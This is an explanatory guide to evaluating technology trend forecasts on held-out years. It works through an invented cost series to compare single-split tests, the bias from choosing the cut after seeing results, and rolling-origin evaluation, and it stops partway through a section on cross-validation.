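# Testing technology forecasts on held-out years: chronological splits, sliding windows and rolling-origin evaluation

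## What it means to test a technology forecast on held-out years

A technology forecast predicts when a machine, material or process will appear, how well it will perform, what it will cost or how fast it will spread. Nobody can know beforehand whether such a forecast is accurate (US National Research Council, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies*, 2010). But a researcher can test the method behind it by fitting the method to the early years of a record, using it to forecast the later years, and comparing those forecasts with what happened. The later years are called held-out years because they play no part in the fit.

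Testing a forecast on held-out years requires a numerical record and a method explicit enough to rerun from an earlier date. Trend extrapolation meets both conditions. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes it as fitting a line or curve to historical data, then extending it into the future. This assumes that the past trend will continue, and a hold-out test shows how well that assumption would have worked in the past.

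### Indicators and their records

A technology indicator is a number that tracks the state of a technology over time. Examples include unit cost, such as dollars per watt of solar module; performance measures, such as hard disk capacity; and yearly counts of patents or scientific papers in a field. For AI systems, a common indicator is the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to successive models.

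Most of these records are short. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost series for 66 technologies, many of them only 15 or 20 points long. The shortest, for the sweetener sorbitol, has 8 points and the longest, for American milk, has 79; DNA sequencing has 13. Part of the reason is that a series can only cover years for which someone recorded the costs. The chemical series all break off together because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The figures also tend to be annual, so thirty years of commercial history yields thirty observations, about as many as six weeks of daily share prices.

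The records also trend, often steeply. The cost of a watt of solar photovoltaic capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. The held-out values therefore mostly lie outside the range of the earlier values, and a method that works only within that range will fail. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) lists trends, structural breaks (lasting changes in the process behind a series) and very short histories among the features that make forecasting harder than other machine-learning tasks. A single technology record can easily have all three.

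Another problem is that the product being priced can change over time. Early and late television sets are hardly the same product, so a falling price per set understates the progress. Farmer and Lafond, whose data include televisions, judged that correcting every series for such changes would take too much work. They left the noise in and expected that cleaner data would give better forecasts.

### Four ways to extend a trend

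Here $p_t$ is the unit cost in year $t$ and $y_t = \ln p_t$ is its natural logarithm. Logs are convenient because a constant percentage fall in cost becomes a straight line. A slope of −0.10 means cost falls by just under 10 per cent a year.

The exponential trend, a generalised form of Moore's law, takes that straight line literally:

$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the yearly rate of change and $e_t$ is noise that affects only one year. The forecaster fits the line by least squares and extends it.

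The random walk with drift has the same average rate of change but treats shocks differently:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t, \qquad \hat{y}_{t+h} = y_t + \hat{\mu}h$$

A shock $n_t$ stays in the series permanently, so the forecast starts from the latest observation and adds the estimated drift $\hat{\mu}$ for each of the $h$ years ahead. This drift estimate is the average yearly change, which equals the last value minus the first, divided by the number of yearly steps between them, because the values in between cancel out. On their data, Farmer and Lafond found this version more accurate on average than the fitted line, especially over short horizons.

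Wright's law, also known as the experience curve, replaces the calendar with production. If $X_t$ is the total number of units ever made,

$$y_t = a - b \ln X_t$$

and every doubling of $X_t$ multiplies cost by $2^{-b}$. With $b = 0.32$, for example, each doubling takes off about 20 per cent. When cumulative production itself grows at a steady percentage rate, $\ln X_t$ is a straight line in time and Wright's law becomes an exponential trend. The two methods do often give similar results, as Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2018), in *How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?*, note in a study of 51 products and technologies. A forecaster who relies on Wright's law also needs a figure for future production, which is a second thing to get wrong.

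Some indicators cannot grow for ever. The share of households with a telephone stops at 100 per cent, and so does a benchmark score. For these, forecasters often use an S-curve, most simply the logistic:

$$Q(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

$L$ is the ceiling, $k$ the early growth rate and $t_0$ the midpoint, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow.

### A worked forecast

The series below gives the unit cost of an imaginary technology over twelve years. The calculations from here on use this series.

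| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of unit cost | 0 | −0.10 | −0.22 | −0.30 | −0.41 | −0.50 | −0.52 | −0.53 | −0.60 | −0.75 | −0.90 | −1.04 |
| Unit cost (year 1 = 1) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

Cost falls by roughly a tenth a year at first, hardly moves between years 6 and 8, and then falls faster than before. Real series have plateaus like this one, and a forecaster in the middle of one does not know how long it will last.

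Suppose the forecaster makes a forecast at the end of year 9. Year 9 is then the forecast origin, the last date whose data the forecaster may use. The forecaster fits the model to years 1 to 9, the training period, and uses years 10 to 12, the test period or hold-out, only to score the forecasts. The horizon is the time from the origin to the target date, so it is one year for a forecast of year 10 and three years for a forecast of year 12.

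Take the random walk with drift. Between year 1 and year 9 the log of cost went from 0 to −0.60 in eight steps, an average yearly change of −0.075. The forecast for year 10 is −0.60 − 0.075 = −0.675. The actual value is −0.75. The log error is the actual value minus the forecast, both in logs:

$$-0.75 - (-0.675) = -0.075$$

A negative error means that the technology was cheaper than forecast, here by about 7 per cent, since $e^{-0.075}$ is 0.93. (The error equals the drift only because cost happened to fall at exactly twice its average rate that year.) The same method forecasts −0.825 for year 12, where the log error is −0.215, meaning that the technology was 19 per cent cheaper than forecast. A least-squares line through the same nine years gives a more accurate forecast for year 10, −0.73, because the plateau has left the year 9 value above the line and extending the line implies that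 cost will return to it.

This exercise is called a hindcast, or backtest. It is a forecast made now for a past date, using only data from before an earlier origin. Bailey, Bui and colleagues, who applied the idea to technology prices, describe it as pretending to be at a given time in the past and forecasting up to the present. The similar word "backcasting" has been used in other senses. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, uses it for forecasting backwards, such as estimating the 1980s from 1991 to 2001 data. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, use it for fitting a curve to a data set that is already complete.

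### Fit, hindcast and forecast in advance

A claim that a method "predicts the data well" may be based on goodness of fit, a hindcast or a forecast published in advance. These kinds of evidence differ a good deal in strength, but a chart with a smooth line through the points can illustrate any of them.

Goodness of fit measures how close a curve passes to the points used to fit it. A common measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. The course slides *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, which accompany a textbook by Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, point out that the one-year-ahead predictions software reports for a fitted curve are often not true forecasts, because their parameters come from the whole record. In the invented series, the average yearly change over all twelve years is −0.095. Adding that to the year 9 value gives a "prediction" of −0.695 for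 year 10, which misses by 0.055, while the forecast from year 9 missed by 0.075. The error is smaller because the average already includes the steep falls of years 10 to 12.

A hindcast fits the parameters without data from the later years. Farmer and Lafond chose it for that reason, and because it follows the same steps as a real forecast. But a researcher who already knows that solar power became cheap may choose it as the example, or choose a method that happens to suit it. This is one form of look-ahead, the use of information that was not available at the forecast origin.

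When a forecast is published before the event, the forecaster cannot know the outcome. Armstrong considers this the ideal test but concedes that the forecaster may be unable to wait that long. He also reports some evidence that testing on withheld past data is a decent substitute for mechanical methods. Critics of the M-Competition, a large contest of forecasting methods on withheld data, objected that the events had already happened. Its organiser, Spyros Makridakis, then ran a second contest in real time and found similar results. Armstrong is less confident about testing expert judgement on past events, because experts can hardly set aside what they know of the outcome. Models that learn from very large data sets raise a related worry. For AI weather models, *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) accepts only real-time forecasts and forecasts for years after the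 training data as fully out-of-sample.

### Why a close fit can forecast badly

In 1945 the economist Milton Friedman built a regression model of how long alloys for turbine blades would last at high temperature. As Armstrong retells the story, the model had a high $R^2$ and did well on every relevant statistic. Friedman used it to design two new alloys. The model predicted that they would survive several hundred hours, but each ruptured in less than four hours in the laboratory.

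Broader evidence points the same way, though less strongly. Armstrong cites a study in which Pant and Starbuck compared 13 methods on the 1,001 series of the M-Competition. They used average percentage errors to rank the methods by fit and again by forecast accuracy. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49 for forecasts one period ahead and only 0.2 for forecasts six periods ahead. Fit therefore gives some indication of forecast accuracy, but less at longer horizons. Because technology forecasts often look a decade ahead, fit is a poor basis for choosing a method for them.

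One cause is that each extra parameter lets a curve pass closer to the training data, including noise that will not recur. *Forbidden Knowledge and Specialized Training* (2022) describes how, for regression models, the gap between accuracy inside and outside the sample is widest when many parameters are estimated, so a forecaster who selects on fit will tend to choose a model that is too complicated.

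In the invented series, one extra parameter is enough to improve the fit and worsen the forecast. A straight line through the logs of years 1 to 9 has an $R^2$ of 0.95. Adding a squared term, which allows the line to bend, raises $R^2$ to 0.99, mostly because the bend accommodates the plateau. But the curve reaches its lowest point soon after year 10 and then turns upward. For year 12 it forecasts −0.58, while the straight line forecasts −0.88 and the actual value is −1.04, so the curve's log error is almost three times the line's. If the plateau had lasted, the curve would have been the better guess, and the first nine years of data could not have shown whether it would last.

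S-curves have a more specific problem, which no amount of care in fitting removes. The logistic curve follows the growth equation

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = kQ\left(1 - \frac{Q}{L}\right)$$

and the ceiling $L$ enters only through the bracket. When a technology has reached 5 per cent of its ceiling, the bracket equals 0.95, and growth is only 5 per cent slower than it would be with no ceiling at all. Ordinary noise easily hides a difference of that size. Early data thus say a lot about $k$ and very little about $L$. Sandberg and colleagues also construct S-curves whose growth is exactly exponential up to half the ceiling. Below that point, even unlimited data without any noise could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one.

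Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, used simulation to measure the error in ceilings estimated from early data. He generated 10,000 artificial logistic series with a known ceiling, fitted curves to the early part of each and compared the estimated ceilings with the true one. When the data reached 5 per cent of the ceiling, the median estimate was 0.4 of the true value, even with a fitting method matched to the noise. Ordinary nonlinear least squares had a better median, 0.7, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling. The downward bias lasted until 30 to 40 per cent of the curve was visible. Practitioners know of this bias; according to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, a fitted S-curve will flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows.

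Held-out years expose this weakness, which a plot of the fit would not show. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) compared S-curve forecasts with those of a simple ARIMA model, a standard time-series method from the family that includes the random walk with drift. The errors were mostly about the same size, and the paper concluded that the simpler model was preferable.

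S-curves can forecast better when information about the ceiling comes from outside the technology's own data. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, assembled growth records for 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and built their shared regularities into a Bayesian forecasting method. In backtests, its central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even when made decades ahead, with the technology at 5 per cent of its ceiling. This is a large improvement on fitting each curve alone. However, all 120 technologies reached maturity, and a forecaster at the 5 per cent mark cannot yet know whether a new technology will.

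## Splitting the record once: where to cut and what the result shows

The simplest way to hold out years is to cut the record once, which gives the test only one forecast origin. This single-split test is easy to run and explain, but the choice of cut can determine which method performs best.

### The steps in order

The order matters, because a researcher who takes the steps out of turn can let the results influence the design.

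1. State the question and the horizon. "Which method best forecasts unit cost three years ahead?" is a question that a test can answer. "Is this method good?" is too vague.
2. Choose the cut, the methods and the error measure, and write them down before computing any forecast error.
3. Fit each method to the training period only.
4. Forecast every year of the test period from the cut, without updating the fit along the way.
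5. Compute the errors and compare them with those of a baseline, a simple method such as "no change".
6. Refit the chosen method to the whole record and use that fit for the real forecast.

Fitting includes choosing the variables, the type of curve and the outliers to discard, as well as estimating parameters, and all of it should rest on the training period alone. This is easy to get wrong. In *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982*, Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2006) fitted a regression to 19 jets that first flew before 1960 and used it to predict when seven later jets would fly. But they took their four explanatory variables, such as top speed and payload, from an earlier study by Joseph Martino, who had worked with all 26 jets. He had chosen the variables partly by stepwise regression, which adds or drops variables according to how much they improve the fit,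 so the model included some information from the test aircraft.

The last step, refitting, produces a model that the test did not score, but the invented cost series shows why it is necessary. Extending the drift forecast from year 9 to year 15 gives a log cost of −1.05, almost exactly the level already reached in year 12. Refitting to all twelve years gives a drift of −0.095 and, starting from year 12, a forecast of −1.32 for year 15, or about 27 per cent of the year 1 cost. The test score describes the procedure, which the forecaster repeats with more data.

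### How published studies have cut their records

Tsai and colleagues give the best overview of practice. In October 2022 they searched two databases for studies published since 1990 that extrapolate technology trends, and found 5,498 records. They read 327 articles in full and kept 25. An article had to describe its methods and technologies clearly, state its data sources and indicators, and measure accuracy on a hold-out sample. Because an article could fail on any of these, the 302 rejections do not show how many studies lacked a hold-out test.

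A few of the 25, including Farmer and Lafond's, move the forecast origin through the record. Most cut it once. Eight of the single splits are these:

| Indicator | Training period | Test period | Share held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flights of US fighter jets | 19 jets, 1944–1959 | 7 jets, 1960–1982 | 27% of jets |
| Release years of main battle tanks | 27 tanks, 1941–1978 | 11 tanks, 1980–1994 | 29% of tanks |
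| Patent applications in nine industries | 30 years, 1965–1994 | 5 years, 1995–1999 | 14% |
| Monthly laser patents | 372 months to March 2007 | 93 months to December 2014 | 20% |
| Robotics papers | 21 years, 1996–2016 | 3 years, 2017–2019 | 13% |
| Power efficiency of white OLEDs (organic light-emitting diodes) | 1999–2002 | 2003–2006 | half the years |
| Yield of Bt cotton in India | 11 years from 2002–03 | 4 years to 2016–17 | 27% |
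| Performance of 25 technologies | all years to 2004 | 5 years, 2005–2009 | varies |

Most of these studies hold out between an eighth and three tenths of the record. The OLED study by Tsai and colleagues is the exception, and also the most fragile, because it has only ten observations in all. Each method had only a handful of points to fit. Two of the three methods were S-curves with three parameters each, which leaves very little data to show whether the curve is the right shape.

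The fighter jet split looks conventional by number of aircraft but is extreme by number of years, because Inman and colleagues used 16 years of data to forecast the next 23. Their regression had an $R^2$ of 0.94 and a standard error of 3.2 years on the earlier jets. On the seven later jets it missed by an average of 6.4 years, and it predicted too early a date for six of them. For the F-4E, which first flew in 1967, it predicted 1959, which was before the forecast origin. The competing method, TFDEA, estimates how fast the best available combinations of features improve, then works out when a new design should become feasible. It missed by 3.7 years on average. Inman and colleagues caution that having only seven aircraft limits what a statistical test can show.

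The forecasters took the specifications of the later jets as known and predicted only when each would fly. The test therefore does not show how well they could have predicted what jets would be able to do by 1982, which is closer to what most people want from a technology forecast.

Studies that introduce a new method also tend to report that it outperformed the alternatives. Among the 25 studies, this holds for those that applied equations from ecology to skyscrapers and airliners, those that applied neural networks to patents and robotics papers, and the Indian cotton study. In the cotton study, *Technology Forecasting for Envisioning Bt Technology Scenario in Indian Agriculture*, Ray, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2022) compared a standard forecasting model with their improved version, which did better on the four test years. The new methods may well be better, but in each case the people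 who proposed the method also chose the cut, and Tsai and colleagues report where the cuts fell but seldom explain why.

### Rules for placing the cut

Holding out a fixed share of the record, such as the last 20 per cent, is the easiest rule to state and leaves little room for tailoring the cut. But it ties the length of the test to the length of the record instead of to how far ahead the forecast must reach. In a fifteen-year record, the last 20 per cent is three years. If a decision depends on costs ten years from now, a three-year test provides little evidence of how accurate the forecast will be.

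Another option is to hold out a fixed number of final years. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) did this for 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory and car batteries, testing on 2005 to 2009 and training on everything earlier. This tests every technology on the same five calendar years, but the training periods differ greatly in length. The galvanic cell entered the data in 1780 and had more than two centuries of history before the cut, while liquid crystal on silicon, a display technology, appeared in 2004 and had one year.

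The five-year test period also affected the ranking of the methods. Sood and colleagues measured performance by the best product on the market, which often stays the same for years and then jumps. They included a "no change" forecast, which repeats the last training value. When none of the models used outside information, this forecast had a median error of 0.24 across the technologies, compared with 0.45 for an exponential trend and 0.27 to 0.31 for three kinds of S-curve. Only their own model, which forecasts jumps and the waits between them, had a lower median error, at 0.20.

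A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat over a short test period if improvements are infrequent. The estimated average wait between improvements was five years or more for 12 of the 25 technologies, so a five-year test period for one of these will often contain one jump or none. The same forecast would probably have done much worse over fifteen years, so its five-year result doesn't show that technologies hardly improve.

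This suggests making the test period at least as long as the forecast horizon, so a ten-year forecast needs at least ten held-out years. Errors usually grow with distance, and a method that does well over two years can do poorly over ten. A longer test period leaves fewer years for training. With a twenty-year record, ten years remain to fit, which may be enough for a drift but is rarely enough for an S-curve. With a twelve-year record, only two remain, and the forecaster should say that the record cannot support a ten-year test. Even a test period of the right length contains only one forecast at the full horizon, which is the main reason for moving the origin and repeating the test.

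Econometricians have looked at the same trade-off from the side of statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, point out that more test observations give more information about accuracy, while more training observations give better parameter estimates and hence, usually, better forecasts. Suppose that there are $R$ training observations and $P$ test observations, and that the forecaster estimates the parameters only once. Suppose also that the researcher wants to know whether the forecasts are too high or too low on average. The variance of the average test error is then roughly

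$$\frac{S}{P} + \frac{V}{R}$$

The first term is ordinary noise in the test years, which averages out as $P$ grows. The second comes from errors in the estimated parameters. It does not average out over the test period, because every forecast inherits the same errors, and only a longer training period reduces it. For a record of fixed length, the sum is smallest when

$$\frac{P}{R} = \sqrt{\frac{S}{V}}$$

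In some simple cases $S$ and $V$ are equal, and the best split gives half the record to training and half to testing. Where parameter errors matter less, the test period should be longer. Clark and McCracken suggest as a rule of thumb that the ratio of the test period to the training period be at least one, "and perhaps much higher". Of the eight studies in the table, only the OLED study has a test period as long as its training period.

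That does not make the other seven wrong, because Clark and McCracken base their rule only on power and derive it for long series with a stable relationship between the variables. They also assume that the forecaster sees each new observation before making the next forecast, so the horizon stays the same. In a single-split test of a technology trend, the forecaster makes every forecast from the cut, so the horizon lengthens with each test year. The later years are then harder to forecast, and their errors tend to move together, so they add less information than the same number of independent errors would. For a short annual record, the horizon of the decision is a better starting point than any ratio. The half-and-half rule is still useful for countering the habit of testing on only the last three or four points.

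### Two cuts, two winners

In the invented series, moving the cut by three years reverses the ranking of the two forecasts, "no change" and the random walk with drift. The score is the square root of the average squared log error (root mean squared log error), so lower is better.

Suppose the researcher cuts after year 6 and tests on years 7 to 9. Log cost at the cut is −0.50, so "no change" forecasts −0.50 for all three years. The actual values are −0.52, −0.53 and −0.60, so the errors are −0.02, −0.03 and −0.10. The drift is −0.50 divided by five yearly steps, or −0.10 per year. It gives forecasts of −0.60, −0.70 and −0.80, with errors of 0.08, 0.17 and 0.20. The first row of the table shows the scores for this split, and the other two rows show scores for different periods.

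| Cut | Test period | "No change" | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| After year 6 | Years 7 to 9 | 0.061 | 0.158 |
| After year 9 | Years 10 to 12 | 0.319 | 0.157 |
| After year 6 | Years 7 to 12 | 0.296 | 0.136 |

With the cut after year 6, the "no change" forecast is much more accurate than the drift forecast, because the test period falls on the plateau. With the cut after year 9, "no change" has twice the error of the drift forecast, because cost starts to fall quickly again. The drift forecast has almost the same error both times, since it predicts too large a fall in cost during the plateau and too small a fall afterward. A researcher could publish either result in good faith and with correct arithmetic, but the two results would lead readers to opposite conclusions about which forecast to use.

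The last row keeps the cut after year 6 and extends the test to the end of the record. The drift forecast is now the most accurate by a wide margin. Its rate of −0.10 a year was too fast for the first three years, but cost fell by 0.09 a year over the full six. For this series, the most accurate method from the same origin depends on whether the test covers three years or six, which is another reason to choose the horizon first.

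### Choosing the cut after seeing the results

If the winner can change with the cut, a researcher who tries several cuts and reports the best one will find good results too often. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated the size of this excess for comparisons between a baseline and a larger model that adds one or more parameters to it. In their simplest example, the baseline always forecasts zero and the larger model forecasts the average of past values. If the series consists of yearly changes in log cost, these are the "no change" and drift forecasts.

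The first fraction $\rho$ of the series serves for the initial fit and the rest for the test. The forecaster predicts one step ahead and re-estimates the average as each new value arrives, so this is already a rolling-origin test, but the researcher still has to decide where testing begins. The test statistic is the amount by which the larger model reduces the total squared error, divided by the variance of the errors. When the extra parameter is in truth worthless and the series is long, the statistic behaves like

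$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\left(Z_1^2 - Z_2^2\right) + \ln \rho$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. The term $\ln \rho$ is negative. It reflects the cost of estimating a parameter that does not help, and this cost is larger when the initial training period is short. For any single $\rho$ chosen in advance, the formula gives the threshold that a worthless model will pass only 5 per cent of the time.

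The test's nominal error rate no longer holds once the researcher tries many cuts and chooses among them. Hansen and Timmermann simulated 10,000 series in which the larger model had no real advantage, and tried every cut between 10 and 90 per cent of the way through. With one extra parameter, a nominal 5 per cent test favoured the larger model at one or more cuts in about 15 per cent of the series. With five extra parameters, it did so in 22 per cent. When the nominal rate was tightened to 1 per cent, the true rate was still between 3.7 and 5.5 per cent.

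Late cuts, which leave a short test period, are the most misleading. When the larger model has no real advantage, its best result is most likely to come from a cut between 80 and 90 per cent of the way through the record. Searching only that range raises the false-positive rate from 5 to above 10 per cent. This is partly because test periods after late cuts overlap less, which gives the model more separate chances to do well by luck. Moving the cut from 10 to 20 per cent removes only a ninth of the test observations, so the two results are similar, whereas moving it from 80 to 90 per cent removes half of them and makes the second test nearly independent of the first.

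The signal-to-noise ratio of a real improvement, by contrast, rises with the test period's share of the data. It is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so it is three times as high when 90 per cent of the data is in the test period as when 10 per cent is. A model that wins only on the last few observations is therefore suspect for both reasons. Yet short test periods are common, and Stock and Watson, in an econometrics textbook that Hansen and Timmermann quote, tell readers to choose a date near the end of the sample.

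The proposed correction is to do the search openly. The researcher computes a p-value (the probability of a result at least this good if the larger model were worthless) for every cut in the range and takes the smallest, which must then pass a stricter threshold. For one extra parameter and cuts between 10 and 90 per cent, it must be below 1.3 per cent to count as significant at the 5 per cent level, and below 2.9 per cent at the 10 per cent level.

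They applied this to monthly American stock returns from 1926 to 2010. One model predicted returns from the yield gap between riskier and safer corporate bonds. It appeared to beat a constant forecast if the test period began anywhere from the early 1950s to the early 1970s, with p-values consistently below 5 to 10 per cent, but not if it began earlier or later. The smallest p-value was 3.4 per cent, which looks significant by itself but does not reach even the 10 per cent level after the correction. A second model, based on dividends, had a smallest p-value below 0.1 per cent and remained significant after the correction.

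It is unclear how much this problem affects published work. Clark and McCracken note that the simulations assume a search over every possible cut, whereas researchers probably try only a few, and the effect of such limited searches is less clear. However, Hansen and Timmermann point out that researchers can search collectively without intending to, if many of them each try one cut on the same data and the favourable results shape what others do next.

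Technology forecasters can rarely use the corrected thresholds directly, because the theory behind them needs long series and most cost records are short. A simpler remedy is to choose the cut by a rule unrelated to the results, such as one based on the decision's time horizon, and to write it down before fitting any model. Another is to report the score at every cut the record allows, so that readers can see whether the best-scoring model changes.

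## Moving the forecast origin through the record

Reporting the score at every cut the record allows is close to running a rolling-origin test, in which the forecast origin starts early in the record and moves forward one year at a time. At each origin, the researcher refits the method to the data available by then and forecasts the remaining years. The procedure is also called time series cross-validation or prequential evaluation. Hewamalage and colleagues credit Armstrong and Grohman (1972) with one of the first full explanations of it.

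### The procedure

1. Choose the minimum training length, $m$. For the random walk with drift it is convenient to count yearly changes, because the drift is an average of changes.
2. Place the first origin at the earliest year with that much history. Since $m$ changes require $m + 1$ yearly values, this is year $m + 1$.
3. Fit the method to the data up to and including the origin.
4. Forecast every later year in the record, which gives one forecast at each feasible horizon.
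5. Store the log error of each forecast in a table, with a row for each origin and a column for each horizon.
6. Move the origin forward one year and repeat steps 3 to 5. Stop after the last year but one, since no later origin has anything left to forecast.
7. Summarise the errors in each column separately.

If the record has $T$ yearly values, the earliest origin leaves $T - m - 1$ years to forecast, the next leaves one fewer, and the last leaves a single year. The total number of forecasts is therefore

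$$1 + 2 + \dots + (T - m - 1) = \frac{(T - m - 1)(T - m)}{2}$$

If each forecast requires at least five year-to-year changes of earlier data, forecasting every remaining year from each origin gives 21 forecasts in a twelve-year record and 105 in a twenty-year record. A single split after year 6 of the twelve-year record gives six. The larger totals overstate the evidence because the forecasts overlap and their errors depend on one another. In the twelve-year record, all 21 forecasts are for years 7 to 12.

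### The example series from six origins

In the invented cost series, a minimum of five yearly changes puts the first origin at year 6 and the last at year 11. The window is expanding, so each fit keeps all the earlier years. (A sliding window would drop the oldest year each time it added a new one.)

By year 7, the origin in this example, log cost has fallen from 0 to −0.52 in six steps, so the drift is −0.087 a year and the forecast for year 8 is −0.607. The actual value is −0.53, so the error is 0.077. Repeating this calculation for every origin and horizon fills the table.

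| Origin | 1 year ahead | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 6 | 0.080 | 0.170 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| Year 7 | 0.077 | 0.093 | 0.030 | −0.033 | −0.087 | |
| Year 8 | 0.006 | −0.069 | −0.143 | −0.207 | | |
| Year 9 | −0.075 | −0.150 | −0.215 | | | |
| Year 10 | −0.067 | −0.123 | | | | |
| Year 11 | −0.050 | | | | | |

The top row and the year 9 row are the single-split tests with cuts after years 6 and 9. So the rolling-origin test includes both of the cuts that gave opposite winners, along with four others.

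One year ahead, the root mean square of the drift forecast's six errors is 0.064, against 0.108 for "no change". But from origins 6 to 8, "no change" has the lower error, 0.042 against 0.064, because cost is on its plateau. From origins 9 to 11, its error is more than twice that of the drift forecast, 0.147 against 0.065.

The first three one-year errors are positive and the last three are negative, so the errors average only −0.005. A researcher who looked only at that average would conclude that the method has almost no bias and miss the change in sign.

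The minimum training length still affects the score, much as the choice of cut does in a single-split test. If the researcher requires only two yearly changes and starts at year 3, the one-year error drops from 0.064 to 0.054. This happens because the test now includes three more forecasts from the steady early years, when almost any estimate of the drift worked well, and not because the method has improved. The researcher should therefore set the minimum according to how much data the method needs, before seeing any errors.

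### Reporting errors by horizon

The next table gives the root mean squared log error at each horizon for three methods. The fitted line is the exponential trend, which the researcher refits by least squares at each origin.

| Horizon in years | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 21 |
| "No change" | 0.108 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.395 | 0.464 | 0.540 | 0.299 |
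| Drift | 0.064 | 0.127 | 0.164 | 0.149 | 0.094 | 0.060 | 0.120 |
| Fitted line | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.142 | 0.113 | 0.077 | 0.067 | 0.114 |

The drift forecast is the better choice for forecasting one year ahead, because its error at that horizon is about a third less than the fitted line's. The line does better from three to five years ahead, where errors are larger. Squaring gives those larger errors most of the weight in the average, so the line is slightly better in the last column.

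The average error over all horizons also depends on the length of the record. In a full rolling-origin test with a longest horizon of $N$ years, the average horizon is $(N + 2)/3$, which is 2.7 years for the twelve-year series and 8.7 years for a thirty-year series with the same minimum training length. If two studies report only this average error, the one with the longer record may show a larger error simply because more of its forecasts have long horizons.

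Because there are so few forecasts, the drift forecast appears to become more accurate beyond three years, and its error is smaller at six years than at one. The six-year column holds a single forecast, made in year 6, and by year 12 the fast decline had made up for the plateau. The table gives the number of forecasts beside each error so that readers can spot such cases.

Each column also covers a different set of origins, so a change from one column to the next may reflect the years rather than the horizon. A guide to rolling-origin evaluation on the website of the statistical language R describes two ways of handling this. Its example has 25 observations and forecasts up to three steps ahead. The researcher can use origins 15 to 22, which gives eight forecasts at every horizon, or use origins 17 to 24 and accept eight one-step, seven two-step and six three-step forecasts. The guide recommends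 the second option for small samples, where no observation can be spared.

For the invented series, keeping only origins 6 to 9 gives four drift forecasts at each of the first three horizons, with errors of 0.067, 0.127 and 0.164. These are close to the figures in the table, so most of the increase in error over those three years comes from the longer horizon.

### What each design choice costs

Tashman (2000), in a review for the *International Journal of Forecasting*, observed that researchers had discussed which series to use and how to measure errors, but had not formally analysed how to run the test. This made their studies hard to replicate and compare. Tashman separated several choices that a phrase like "we tested it out of sample" does not specify. For individual series, the review recommended rolling origins, refitted coefficients and more than one test period.

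A fixed origin requires fitting the method only once, but an unusual stretch of years can decide the result, as the two cuts of the example series showed. Rolling the origin gives several forecasts at most horizons instead of one. However, some of these forecasts come from very short training periods and may be worse than any the method would produce with today's longer record.

When the origin moves, the researcher can either refit the coefficients or only update the model, which means adding the new observations and leaving the coefficients unchanged. For the drift method, updating would mean starting each forecast from the latest cost but keeping the drift at −0.10, its value in year 6. Refitting takes more computing, which can be a serious obstacle for large machine-learning models. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, users of such models mostly update them and retrain only occasionally.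 With a dozen annual observations, refitting takes negligible computing time.

The drawback of updating is that any error in the original estimate carries over into every forecast. This does no harm in the invented series. With the drift frozen at −0.10, the one-year error is 0.061, slightly better than the 0.064 from refitting, because the plateau moved the refitted drift closer to zero just before cost began to fall quickly. That was luck, and a forecaster in year 6 could not have counted on it. The stronger reason to refit is that a forecaster who will use all the data for the real forecast should test the same procedure.

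Using several test periods makes the results less dependent on conditions peculiar to one of them. Tashman was concerned about phases of the business cycle, and a plateau in cost raises the same problem. Rolling the origin does not by itself solve this, because ten monthly origins within one year would give ten forecasts from nearly the same conditions. Spreading the tests more widely requires a longer record, or an earlier first origin with less training data before it.

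Tashman also found that few forecasting programs ran such tests adequately, and that general statistical packages and spreadsheet add-ins were especially poor. This is much less of an obstacle now. For example, the R Project's manual page *Time series cross-validation* describes a free function that computes rolling-origin errors, given a series, a forecasting method and a horizon.

### Shuffled cross-validation as an alternative

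Rolling-origin tests use data inefficiently. In the invented series, the first six years never serve as test years, and the early fits rest on only a few changes. Cross-validation, the standard test in most of machine learning, avoids this waste by ignoring chronological order.

In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher shuffles the observations and splits them into $k$ groups of about equal size, called folds. The researcher then fits the model to all but one fold, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until every fold has been the test fold. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each observation is its own fold. Blocked cross-validation skips the shuffling, so each fold is a run of consecutive years. With twelve years and four folds, for example, a fold might contain years 4 to 6 rather than years 2, 7 and 9. Some versions also discard a few observations on either side of the test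 fold, so that the training data are less closely related to it.

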